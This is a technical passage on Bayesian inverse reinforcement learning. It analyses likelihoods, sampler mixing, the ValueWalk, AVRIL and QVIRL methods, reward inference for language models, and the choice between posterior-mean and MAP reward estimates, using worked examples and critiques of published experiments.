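The cancellation needs the softmax denominator, which the convergence proof drops, as noted earlier. Suppose a person chooses tea on 73 of 100 mornings, β is 1, and we count only each morning's own reward. Without the denominator, the likelihood is

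exp(73r₁ + 27r₂) = exp(100m + 23d)

This grows with m, although m should have no effect. With a uniform prior from −1 to 1, the posterior means are 0.99 for tea and 0.96 for coffee, when the correct values are about 0.5 and −0.5. The identified difference between the two rewards is also wrong, because these means predict tea on only 51% of mornings.

The proof works without the shortcut. It requires the log-density to be concave up to an error that doesn't grow with the number of states N, and its rate of change to grow at most in proportion to N. If Rmax shrinks as 1/N, both conditions still hold with the denominators included, though with larger constants. Ramachandran and Amir also compared samples for a 16-state problem with rewards that had produced the same trajectory, and found the two scatter plots very close. This is some evidence that their program used a sensible likelihood, but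 the plots cover only two of the 16 states.

### Slow movement along a ridge

A correct sampler can give misleading results if it stops too early. After 10,000 mornings with independent Gaussian priors (σ = 1), the posterior is a thin ridge, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for d and 0.71 for m. PolicyWalk changes one reward at a time, which moves d by δ and m by δ/2. If δ is much larger than 0.02, the sampler rejects most steps because they leave the ridge. If δ = 0.02, each accepted step moves m by 0.01 in a random direction, so it takes roughly 10,000 accepted steps for m to become nearly independent of its starting value.

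A million accepted steps then give about as much information about the midpoint m as 50 independent draws. The average of m has a standard error of 0.1, while the average of d is accurate to about 0.0001. A run of a few hundred steps would give a midpoint close to its starting value, with a misleadingly small spread. An analyst can detect the problem by starting several runs from widely separated points and comparing the rewards they produce, rather than the behaviour those rewards predict.

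In larger problems the ridge has more dimensions, and moving along it takes coordinated changes to many states' rewards. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long three samplers take to produce one effective sample, meaning as much information as one independent draw:

| States in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with HMC | ValueWalk |
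|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.0 s | 4.2 s | 0.7 s |
| 144 | 246 s | 18 s | 0.8 s |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient of the posterior density to make long moves that stay in probable regions. At 144 states, it makes PolicyWalk 13 times faster. ValueWalk, the paper's own method, also uses HMC but samples Q-values instead of rewards, which makes it another 24 times faster.

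### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

Finding the optimal Q-values of a reward function takes planning. Going the other way takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (expected value, over s', of max_b Q*(s', b))

If the reward depends on the state and action, each set of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function and vice versa. ValueWalk proposes Q-values, computes the likelihood directly from them, and evaluates the prior at the corresponding reward.

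The change of variables needs a correction, because the formula stretches some regions more than others. If p_R is the prior density on rewards, the matching density on Q-values is

p_Q(Q) = p_R(R) × det(I − γPπ)

where Pπ holds the probabilities of moving from one state–action pair to the next under the optimal policy π. The determinant changes whenever π does. Take the kitchen and hallway again, with γ = 0.9. The determinant is 0.01 if staying put is optimal in both rooms, 0.1 if the best policy is to go to the kitchen and stay there, and 0.19 if it is to keep switching rooms. A flat prior on Q-values is therefore not flat on rewards. It gives rewards that favour staying put everywhere 10 times the density of rewards that favour the kitchen, and 19 times the density of rewards that favour constant switching.

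Here, a flat prior on Q-values changes only the weights of the Boltzmann classes, because all rewards in a class share an optimal policy and therefore have the same determinant. The determinant is constant once the data determine which policy is optimal, which probably explains why Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples.

A Gaussian prior on Q-values would distort the inferred reward more, because it favours the smallest Q-values in a class instead of the smallest rewards. In the earlier example, where only staying in the kitchen had a reward, a Gaussian prior on rewards was centred on 0.75 for staying there and slightly below zero for everything else. Independent Gaussian priors on the Q-values would centre the class on rewards of 0.10 for staying in the kitchen, −1.36 for leaving it, −0.41 for going to it and −0.86 for staying in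 the hallway. The person would then seem to dislike everything except staying in the kitchen. ValueWalk avoids this by keeping its prior on rewards. On a 3 × 3 grid, its samples did not differ significantly from PolicyWalk's in any of the nine states.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the weights of a neural network that computes Q-values. It applies the reward prior at a chosen set of points and omits the determinant. The argument above doesn't apply here because network weights and rewards don't correspond one to one, so the design of the network can affect which equivalent rewards are probable.

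The samples from the 3 × 3 grid also have features that a simpler approximation would have to reproduce. The demonstrator heads for a terminal state with a reward of 10, but the posterior also allows mildly negative rewards there, as long as the other states have negative rewards too, because the demonstrator may only be escaping further losses. The rewards are strongly correlated, and some of their distributions are skewed or have sharp edges.

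### What a simpler posterior does to flat directions

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a convenient family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches it for the member q that maximises

(average log-likelihood under q) − KL(q ‖ prior)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the family includes the true posterior, this optimization finds it. The first term is constant along an unidentified direction, so only the KL term matters there. That term is smallest when q has the same distribution as the prior within each class of equivalent rewards. Variational inference with a rich enough family therefore preserves the within-class prior.

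A restricted family may be unable to do this. A common choice, called mean-field, treats all the parameters as independent. For the two drinks, that rules out a ridge on which r₁ and r₂ rise and fall together. The best independent Gaussians have to fit inside the ridge, so they shrink as it gets thinner:

| Mornings observed | Standard deviation of r₁, exact | Standard deviation of r₁, mean-field |
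|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The means are still right, at 0.5 and −0.5, but they depend on the prior within the class of equivalent rewards, and the approximation now makes them look nearly certain. The mean-field approximation would have been almost exact if the analyst had used d and m as the parameters, because those two are independent. Coordinates that separate the identified part from the rest are harder to find in a larger problem.

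### AVRIL's single Q-function

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought variational inference to problems too large for the samplers of the time. Their method, AVRIL, trains two neural networks together. One gives a Gaussian distribution q for the reward of each state or state–action pair, and the other gives a single estimate of the Q-values. For each observed step from (s, a) to (s', a'), the objective adds up three terms:

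log P(a | s) − KL(q(R) ‖ prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s', a'))

The first term favors accurate predictions of the demonstrator's actions. The second pulls the reward distribution towards the prior, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The third makes the two networks agree, since Q(s, a) − γQ(s', a') is the reward that the Q-values imply.

Chan and van der Schaar observe that a network trained only on the first term can add the same number to all its outputs in a state without changing its predictions. The other two terms remove this freedom. Chan and van der Schaar write that this need not introduce bias, which is true of the policy, but it does select one reward from the equivalence class, because changing the number is a form of potential shaping. They also prove that the KL term penalises half the square of the implied reward, and call this a sparsity regulariser. A squared penalty shrinks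 large rewards most and does not specifically push rewards to exactly zero, so the selected reward is closer to the smallest-norm reward selected by a Gaussian prior.

The variance of q is a more serious problem. In the objective as printed, all three terms are sums over the observed steps, so copying every demonstration a hundred times multiplies the whole objective by a hundred and the variance of q at the maximum doesn't change. Under Bayes' rule, a hundred times as much evidence would narrow the posterior of the identified part, because the prior counts only once.

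When the mean reward agrees with the implied reward, the terms containing the variance v are ½ log v − ½v − ½λ log v, and their sum is largest at v = 1 − λ. The width of the reward distribution therefore depends on λ but not on the number of observations, and it shrinks to zero as λ approaches 1.

This matches what Bajgar and colleagues (2026) found on a 3 × 3 grid, using a version of AVRIL that knows the environment's transition probabilities. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where sampling gave values between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states, and with λ = 0.1, the distribution nearly returned to the prior. The formula predicts the collapse at exactly λ = 0.2 if the agreement term counts once for each of the five actions and the KL term once per state.

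Their own explanation is that AVRIL ties its rewards to one set of Q-values, and so to one policy, although the data are compatible with many policies. This is also correct, because a single Q-function can't represent a whole ridge, however well one tunes λ.

AVRIL can still imitate well. Chan and van der Schaar report that it predicted doctors' decisions to ventilate intensive-care patients more accurately than the other methods they compared. It also trains in minutes, while ValueWalk needed between 2 and 19 hours on three simulated control tasks. But good predictions are evidence about the class of equivalent rewards, and don't support the uncertainty AVRIL reports about the rewards within that class.

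### QVIRL and the sampled posterior

The 2026 method, QVIRL, is also variational but keeps a distribution over Q-values. A neural network gives each state–action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space, and pairs with nearby positions have strongly correlated values. These correlations are essential because the likelihood doesn't change when all the Q-values in a state rise by the same amount. The distribution must therefore be wide over the shared level of those Q-values and narrow over the differences between them.

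The Bellman formula then turns the distribution over Q-values into one over rewards. The formula contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation published by Clark in 1961, which takes the variables two at a time and fits a Gaussian to each maximum. The resulting reward distribution is Gaussian, so its KL divergence from the reward prior has a simple formula. The prior is therefore still defined over rewards, as in ValueWalk, and the covariance matrix of the rewards accounts for the determinant.

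The main test used the 100 random grids mentioned earlier, with β = 2 and demonstrations of at most five steps. The Gaussian prior had mean −1 and standard deviation 3, exactly matching the distribution of the true rewards. Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL with 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid:

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the sampled posterior (Wasserstein) | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
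| Average log-density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Distance between predicted policies (total variation) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

These figures clearly favour QVIRL, even though the researchers had chosen AVRIL's λ to bring it as close as possible to the sampled posterior on ten other grids. For comparison, the prior alone would contain 90% of the true rewards in its 90% intervals and have an average log-density of −2.52. The demonstrations improve that log-density by less than 0.1, which is unsurprising because they visit at most 25 of the 64 states. The test mostly shows that QVIRL returns the prior where the data are uninformative and that AVRIL does not.

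AVRIL comes closest to QVIRL in the last row, where it predicts nearly the same behaviour, relative to the sampled posterior, but its rewards are much worse. That difference matters when the rewards are used for planning. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the optimal policy scores 100, the best policy for AVRIL's mean reward scored −22, compared with 71 for QVIRL and 75 for ValueWalk.

Bajgar and colleagues also tested active learning, in which the algorithm chooses the demonstrator's starting states. One rule picks the start expected to provide the most information about the reward. With up to 30 queries on the grids, QVIRL did almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, QVIRL's queries clearly beat random ones. A rule based on expected information suits unidentified rewards because it assigns no value to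 a query that can't reduce the uncertainty. Simply querying the state with the widest reward distribution could mean choosing the same state repeatedly, even if no demonstration in that environment can narrow the distribution.

QVIRL's prior involves more choices outside small grids. In Lunar Lander and a driving simulator, the researchers use a Gaussian process whose scale and feature weights the algorithm adjusts during training. For two Atari games, they set the weights of four image-similarity measures by hand. QVIRL's version for continuous states also multiplies the KL term by a weight called λ, although the paper lists the absence of a parameter like AVRIL's λ as an advantage. This weight makes no difference in a flat direction, because any positive multiple of the KL term is smallest at the prior, but it changes how far the data can move the identified part. Training compares the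 rewards with the prior only at states in the training batches, so the rewards at other states depend on the network's design.

### Rewards inferred from language models

Recent papers apply the same tools to language models, whose training objectives are hard to infer from their outputs. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of completions of the same prompt, one from an ordinary model and one from a version trained to be less toxic. The reward is a weighted sum of text features taken from the model's internal states, and the probability that the second completion is better is a softmax of the two rewards. The prior on the weights is a zero-mean Gaussian with the same variance for every weight, and the approximate posterior is mean-field.

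Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior, and measure the posterior's volume by the log-determinant of its covariance. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after sequential updating, which they interpret as reduced non-identifiability.

The log-determinant can't support that conclusion. In the drinks example, the exact posterior's log-determinant falls from 0 to −8.3 over 10,000 mornings only because d becomes more certain, while the uncertainty in m doesn't change. The mean-field version falls further, to −15.2, because it wrongly reduces the uncertainty in m as well. The drop reported for Llama is also smaller than it looks, since it amounts to a 16% reduction in the typical weight's standard deviation if the features are the model's 2,048 hidden values. Exact Bayesian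 updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so a gap between the two procedures must come from different amounts of data or from the approximation, including the extra optimisation steps that five rounds allow.

As a second check, Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from how the reward is modeled. The variance of the reward is the sum of each squared feature times the variance of its weight, and the features are scaled to have mean zero. Under the prior alone, the variance would therefore already be proportional to the squared distance from the average training text. Training the original model on the inferred reward gives better evidence. The mean reward from the first round led to broken, evasive text, but the mean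 rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. This supports the estimate for this use but doesn't show that the weights are unique.

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts AVRIL's objective to alignment and identifies a difficulty with it, which is that the Q-network has to learn the values of a reward that is still changing. In *X-KD*, Cai and Yuan (2026) use AVRIL for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. They want the student to learn from the teacher's original reward as well as its outputs. Their prior is Gaussian, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.001.

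Instead of using a separate Q-network, one method defines the Q-value of a token (a word or piece of a word) as the log-softmax of the student's probabilities. This definition removes the free number in each state. With tens of thousands of possible tokens, the softmax denominator is almost constant, so a token's implied reward is close to its probability minus the probability of the next token. A reward defined this way is weak evidence of what the teacher's training encouraged.

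The small λ weakens the connection further. The KL term pulls the mean reward towards zero with a weight of 1, while the agreement term pulls it towards the implied reward with a weight of 0.001. At the optimum, the mean is about a thousandth of the implied reward and the variance is almost equal to the prior's, so the inferred "teacher's reward" is almost exactly the Gaussian prior.

Cai and Yuan report gains over the same distillation method without the reward terms, for example from 13.62 to 13.81 on a standard score for summaries, but no gain on school mathematics for the smallest student model. The gains were largest at λ = 0.001 and shrank at smaller and larger values, a sensitivity Cai and Yuan list as a limitation. With λ this small, the gains seem more likely to come from a mild penalty on jumps in probability between neighbouring tokens than from anything learned about the teacher's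 reward.

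## Posterior mean or most probable reward

An agent usually needs a single reward function to plan with. The two common ways to summarize the posterior as one reward function are the posterior mean, which averages all reward functions weighted by their posterior probability, and the MAP reward, where the posterior density is highest. Ramachandran and Amir argued for the mean in 2007, and Choi and Kim argued for the MAP reward in 2011. Bajgar and colleagues still plan with the mean in their 2026 experiments, where they also test risk-sensitive policies.

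### Why planning with the average works

Fix a policy π and let T^π hold its transition probabilities between states. Its values satisfy V^π = R + γT^π V^π, and solving for V^π gives

V^π(R) = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ R

Each state's value is therefore a weighted sum of rewards, in which the weights are the expected discounted numbers of visits. If a policy makes 3 discounted visits to the kitchen and 7 to the hallway, its value is 3 times the kitchen's reward plus 7 times the hallway's. The weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so averaging over rewards gives

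E[V^π(R)] = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ E[R] = V^π(E[R])

The expected value of any policy equals its value under the mean reward. An optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value in every state. The expected regret of π in a state is E[V*(R)] − E[V^π(R)], and the first term doesn't depend on π, so the same policy also minimises expected regret. This is Theorem 3 of Ramachandran and Amir, and it means that one ordinary planning problem can replace a joint search over policies and rewards.

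As printed, the theorem is that the policy minimises the expected p-norm of the vector of all states' regrets, for all p. The proof supports this for p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the regrets, but not for all p. The result fails for p = ∞, where the norm is the largest regret, as the following example shows. An agent makes one choice, between tea and coffee if it starts in the kitchen, or between cake and biscuits if it starts in the pantry. Two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, tea is better by 8 and cake by 11. Under the second, coffee is better by 9 and biscuits by 10. Under the mean reward, coffee and cake are each better by 0.5, so the policy chooses them. Its largest regret is 8 under the first hypothesis and 10 under the second, an average of 9. Choosing tea and cake gives no regret under the first hypothesis and a largest regret of 10 under the second, an average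 of 5.

This rarely matters, because an agent starts in one state at a time, and its expected return from a known distribution of starting states is a weighted average of those states' values. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) prove the theorem for this expected return and extend it beyond finite state spaces, given bounded rewards. Their method trains a network on behaviour paired with known rewards. With squared error, the network learns to predict the mean reward given the behaviour, so by the theorem, planning with its output is correct in the limit of unlimited training data. Lazzati and Metelli use the same linearity when the agent must also respect a cost limit.

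If somebody wants the reward itself, the theorem doesn't apply, and the best summary depends on how they measure error. Ramachandran and Amir note that the mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. They advise against the MAP reward because posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning typically have several peaks, and one peak represents the others poorly. The mean can also represent them poorly. In the earlier example with the L2 norm fixed at 1 and tea chosen on 62% of mornings, only the pairs (0.91, 0.41) and (−0.41, −0.91) remained. Their average, (0.25, −0.25), describes someone who likes tea and dislikes coffee, which fits neither of the two possible people, although planning with it still correctly leads to tea.

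### Older algorithms as MAP estimates

The first argument for the MAP reward is that many algorithms already compute one. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and gave three ways to pick one. When the whole policy is known, their method picks a reward that makes the demonstrated actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) show the two additions that make this workable: a maximum reward Rmax and a penalty of λ times the sum of absolute rewards. The penalty favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that a larger λ gives a simpler reward.

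Ramachandran and Amir state without proof in their Theorem 2 that if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP reward under a Laplace prior. The penalty does match, since the logarithm of the Laplace density is −|r|/b plus a constant, but the margin is harder to match with a softmax. Suppose a person chose tea over coffee on each of 50 mornings. With β = 1 and b = 1, the MAP difference between the two rewards is 3.9, because a larger difference would lower the log prior more than it raised the log-likelihood. Ng and Russell's objective for the same two drinks is (r₁ − r₂) − λ(|r₁| + |r₂|), which is maximised at (Rmax, −Rmax) if λ is below 1 and at zero if λ is above 1. The equivalence therefore needs a likelihood that grows exponentially with the margin, which the normalised softmax does not provide.

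Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalise the likelihood in this way. They let it be proportional to exp(βf), where f scores how well a reward fits the behaviour, and show that five earlier algorithms maximise the resulting posterior:

| Algorithm | What the score f measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from sampled trajectories | Demonstrator's return minus the optimal return | Uniform |
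| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same difference, possibly squared | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | Smallest gap, over features, between the optimal policy's feature total and the demonstrator's | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between predicted and observed action frequencies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log-likelihood under the maximum-entropy model | Uniform |

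The first row doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because it concerns a different algorithm from Ng and Russell's paper, one without the penalty.

The table shows each method's implicit prior, but a prior alone doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. If the demonstrator is optimal and we know its return exactly, the score in the first row is zero for every reward that makes its policy optimal and negative for all others. A uniform prior leaves the rewards that score zero tied, including the reward that is zero everywhere. A Gaussian prior breaks the tie in favour of the zero reward. A method needs something else, such as a required margin, to avoid choosing the zero reward.

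### The five-state chain

Choi and Kim object to the posterior mean because it averages over the whole space of rewards, including infinitely many that conflict with the observed behaviour. The mean reward can therefore have an optimal policy that the demonstrator didn't follow.

Their example has five states in a row, s₁ to s₅. Action a₁ moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. Action a₂ always returns it to s₁. The true rewards are 0.1 at s₁, 1 at s₅ and 0 in between, and γ is 0.9, so the best policy is to take a₁ in every state. The observer knows the three zeros and sees optimal actions in all five states, but has to infer the rewards at the two ends. Both rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and have Gaussian priors of variance 1 centred on their true values.

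The posterior-mean reward makes a₂ the best action in s₁. With a uniform prior instead, it makes a₂ the best action in both s₁ and s₂. The MAP reward gives the right policy with either prior.

If an agent that can't move further stays where it is, solving for the values shows how far off the means are. The demonstrated policy is optimal when the reward at s₁ is at most 0.26 times the reward at s₅, and the true ratio is 0.1. Above 0.26, a₂ becomes the best action in s₁, and above 0.32 it is also the best in s₂. An agent that takes a₂ in s₁ stays there forever and earns a return of 1.0 under the true reward, instead of the 2.14 it could have earned.

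The example favors the MAP reward more than it appears to. Choi and Kim write that the prior mean equals the true reward, but the limits of 0 and 1 cut off most of each Gaussian. The means of the truncated priors are about 0.47 for s₁ and 0.54 for s₅, a ratio of 0.87. Only the peak of the prior is at the true reward, so the MAP estimate starts from the right answer, while the data have to move the mean a long way.

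The data may also be weak. Choi and Kim don't state β for this example, but with β = 1, a softmax demonstrator with the true rewards would choose a₂ on 47% of its visits to s₁, so one observed a₁ there would be little evidence of which action is better.

The example also doesn't contradict Theorem 3, which is about the average over the posterior. Under the uniform prior, only 13% of the possible reward pairs make a₁ optimal everywhere. If the posterior still gives enough weight to the other pairs, taking a₂ in s₁ is better on average, even though it is worse for this particular true reward.

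### Averaging inside and outside the optimal region

If a policy π is optimal under two rewards R₁ and R₂, it is also optimal under any weighted average of them, because each policy's value is linear in the reward. The rewards that make π optimal therefore form a convex set.

Linear inequalities also describe the set of rewards for which π is optimal. Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for rewards that depend on the state, π is optimal when the expected value of the next state is at least as high under π's action as under any other. These values are computed for π, so they are linear in R, and each comparison gives one linear inequality. Choi and Kim call this set the reward optimality region. In the chain, its boundary is the line where the ratio of the two unknown rewards is 0.26.

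Now split the posterior mean into two parts:

E[R | D] = P(inside) × E[R | inside] + P(outside) × E[R | outside]

where "inside" means that the demonstrator's policy is optimal. The first average always lies in the region. Only the second can pull the total out of it, and its pull depends on the probability outside and the size of the rewards there. It doesn't matter that there are infinitely many such rewards. If an analyst treats the demonstrator in the chain as perfect, the posterior under a uniform prior contains only rewards in the region, and their average ratio is 0.13, close to the true 0.1. With a softmax and a good model, enough data have nearly the same effect, because the posterior concentrates on one equivalence class and its rewards share their optimal policies.

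Lazzati and Metelli prove a version of this for their priors. If the demonstrator is optimal, then in the states it visits, the average of all rewards that explain its policy is, after rescaling, 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for every other action. Planning with that average in the same environment gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward. They prove the same for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy demonstrators.

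The posterior mean has another advantage when the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, because the prior within each class then can't affect which policy is optimal for the mean in the demonstrator's own environment. Any two rewards in a class differ by shaping or redistribution, and an average of such changes is another change of the same kind. Two analysts who agree about the probabilities of the classes will therefore choose the same policy, even if they disagree about whether tea is good or coffee is bad.

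### The gridworld experiments

Choi and Kim compared the two summaries on square grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 cells. The agent moves in one of four directions, but with probability 0.3 it goes in a random direction instead. The grid is divided into equal square regions, each with its own reward weight. The true weights come from a Gaussian centred on zero and limited to between −1 and 1. The discount factor γ is 0.99. Each training set contains 10 trajectories of 50 steps from the demonstrator's policy, and the results are averages over 10 sets.

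The posterior-mean method is Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, and the MAP method uses gradient ascent on the posterior. In the table, both use the same softmax likelihood. Weight error is the Euclidean distance between the learned and true weights. Value loss is the return, measured under the true reward, that an agent loses by planning with the learned reward.

| Grid, number of weights | Prior | Weight error: mean | Weight error: MAP | Value loss: mean | Value loss: MAP |
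|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 × 24, 36 | Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 24 × 24, 144 | Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32, 64 | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32, 64 | Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32, 256 | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
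| 32 × 32, 256 | Gaussian | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

MAP does better than the posterior mean in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Choi and Kim's claim that it was "consistently better" on both measures holds only with the Gaussian prior, where most of the margins are small. With the uniform prior, the MAP weights are further from the truth in all four problems, and in one of them the MAP policy also loses far more, 1.63 against 0.35.

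The first two rows show that weight error and behaviour can be nearly unrelated. Replacing the uniform prior with the true Gaussian prior cut the MAP weight error from 4.45 to 0.83, but the value loss stayed near 0.15.

Most of that improvement seems to come from the scale of the weights. The paper gives the variance of the true weights as 0.1, but the errors make more sense if 0.1 is the standard deviation. In that case, guessing zero for every weight would give errors of about 0.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.6 in the four problems, as good as or better than either method with the Gaussian prior. The uniform prior allows weights up to 1, and a softmax fits a record of good choices better when the rewards are large. An error of 4.45 over 36 weights means a typical learned weight was about 0.7, seven times the size of a typical true weight. Multiplying all the weights by seven would not change the best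 policy.

The value losses need a different explanation. By Theorem 3, the posterior mean has the lowest expected loss if the prior and likelihood are right and the calculation is exact. Yet with the true Gaussian prior and 36 weights, its loss was 2.21, against 0.16 for MAP. Some of this gap may be chance, since there were only ten training sets, and a sampler that stops too early would add error. The mean's loss also fell, suspiciously, to 0.54 when the number of weights quadrupled. The likelihood was probably wrong as well, because Choi and Kim assume an optimal demonstrator but model it with a softmax. If β is too low, the posterior keeps too much probability on rewards that conflict with the demonstrations, which hurts the mean more than the MAP estimate. This is a practical reason to prefer MAP when β is uncertain.

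MAP also took much less computation. The sampler must solve a planning problem for each new reward and took much longer to converge. The paper has no posterior-mean results for its two largest sets of weights (576 and 1,024). The gradient method checks whether a new reward is still in the optimality region of a policy it has already found, which made it 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. But it may stop at a local peak, so its answer isn't always the true MAP reward.

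### The car race

The second test was a simplified car race with 3,150 states and 5 actions. The reward had 5 weights, one each for reaching the goal, leaving the track, and being on the track at zero, low or high speed. Steering worked with probability 0.9 at low speed and 0.6 at high speed. The priors on the weights were Gaussian with variance 1, with mean 1 for the goal and 0 for the others. Each of the 10 training sets had 5 trajectories.

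For a demonstrator who preferred low speed, both summaries recovered similar weights and the right policy. The other demonstrator had a weight of 1 for the goal, 0.1 for high speed and 0 for the rest, and here the policies differed:

| | Goal weight | High-speed weight | Steps to goal | Steps at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 1.00 | 0.10 | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| Posterior mean | 0.96 | 0.32 | 33.0 | 22.2 |
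| MAP | 1.00 | 0.29 | 24.8 | 16.0 |

Both summaries gave high speed about three times its true value. The mean's ratio of speed to goal was slightly higher (0.33, against 0.29 for MAP), and its car drove fast for longer before it finished. The differences in steps to the goal and steps at high speed are statistically significant. As evidence for MAP in general, however, this result has the same weakness as the chain result, because the prior peaked at the true goal weight and close to the true speed weight.

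Later work often repeats the conclusion without these qualifications. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* restates the objection to the mean, and *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) describes MAP inference as more accurate because it uses the prior, although the posterior mean uses the same prior. Sampling has become much faster for some kinds of data. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) replaced the softmax over Q-values with a likelihood for preferences between trajectories, and drew 100,000 rewards for an Atari game in about five minutes on a laptop. For the 2020 version of that method, Brown and colleagues drew 200,000 rewards and trained policies on both the mean and the MAP reward.

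### The most probable reward depends on the coordinates

A probability density measures probability per unit of volume, so its peak can move when we describe the same rewards with different numbers. The previous section gave the factor for changing from rewards to Q-values in the kitchen and hallway example. It is 0.01 for rewards that favour staying put in both rooms, and 0.1 for rewards that favour going to the kitchen and staying there. Suppose the posterior over rewards has one peak of each kind, and the "stay put" peak is five times as high as the "kitchen" peak. After the change to Q-values, the "kitchen" peak is twice as high as the "stay put" peak. An analyst who works with rewards and one who works with Q-values therefore have the same posterior, but their MAP estimates lead to different policies.

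The peak can also move when we consider only part of the reward. Take a uniform prior between −1 and 1 for the rewards of tea and coffee, with β = 1, and suppose a person chooses tea on 8 of 10 mornings. The density over pairs is highest where the difference d is 1.39, which fits the observed frequency exactly. But the most probable value of d is only 0.89, because more pairs have small differences than large ones, which the MAP estimate over pairs ignores. The posterior mean of d is 0.83 whether we average d directly or subtract the two average rewards.

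Averaging before or after a transformation is only guaranteed to give the same result if the transformation is linear, like this one. Choi and Kim prove that the optimal values V* and Q* are convex functions of the reward, so averaging Q* over the posterior generally gives higher values than computing Q* from the average reward, and it can favour a different action. Theorem 3 applies to averages of rewards, not averages of Q*. The average of Q* is the expected return of an agent that will learn the true reward right after its next action, which most agents won't.

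### Ties

In the same example, the MAP reward isn't unique. Every pair from (1, −0.39) to (0.39, −1) has a difference of 1.39 and the same posterior density, so the pair the optimiser returns depends on where it starts. In all these pairs the person likes tea and dislikes coffee, but the strength of the dislike ranges from 0.39 to 1. An analyst who publishes one of them as "the most probable reward" is therefore reporting a strength that depends on the optimiser's starting point.

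A Laplace prior has the same problem, because it gives every pair on the segment from (d, 0) to (0, −d) the same density. When we know d, the posterior mean is the midpoint of that segment, (d/2, −d/2). It is unique, but it hides that the data don't show whether tea is good or coffee is bad.

A Gaussian prior has no such ties within an equivalence class, since each class has one smallest reward. Qiao and Beling's MAP problem, with a Gaussian prior and a perfectly optimal demonstrator, also has a single solution. The prior, rather than the demonstrator's behavior, makes the objective strictly convex, and a strictly convex function has only one minimum on a convex set.

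### Large rewards dominate the mean

Suppose the posterior gives 90% probability to "tea is better by 1" and 10% to "coffee is better by 20". Under the mean reward, coffee is better by 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. Choosing coffee has an expected regret of 0.9, compared with 2 for tea, so coffee is the right choice by Theorem 3, although tea is probably better.

This is sensible if the 1 and the 20 are in the same units. If β is known, the consistency of a softmax demonstrator's choices provides those units. But if the demonstrator is optimal, or β is unknown, behaviour can't determine the scale of either hypothesis, and the second preference is twenty times as strong only because of the prior. Changing the 20 to a 5 changes the recommendation to tea without changing what either hypothesis predicts about an optimal demonstrator. In these cases, the posterior-mean policy is sensitive to the within-class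 prior even in the original environment, as long as the data rule out neither hypothesis.

With a very heavy-tailed prior, the posterior mean may not be finite. If a person has always chosen tea, the likelihood does not fall as d grows. A Cauchy prior on d, whose tails shrink only as 1/d², then gives a posterior with an infinite mean, and averages of posterior samples do not converge.

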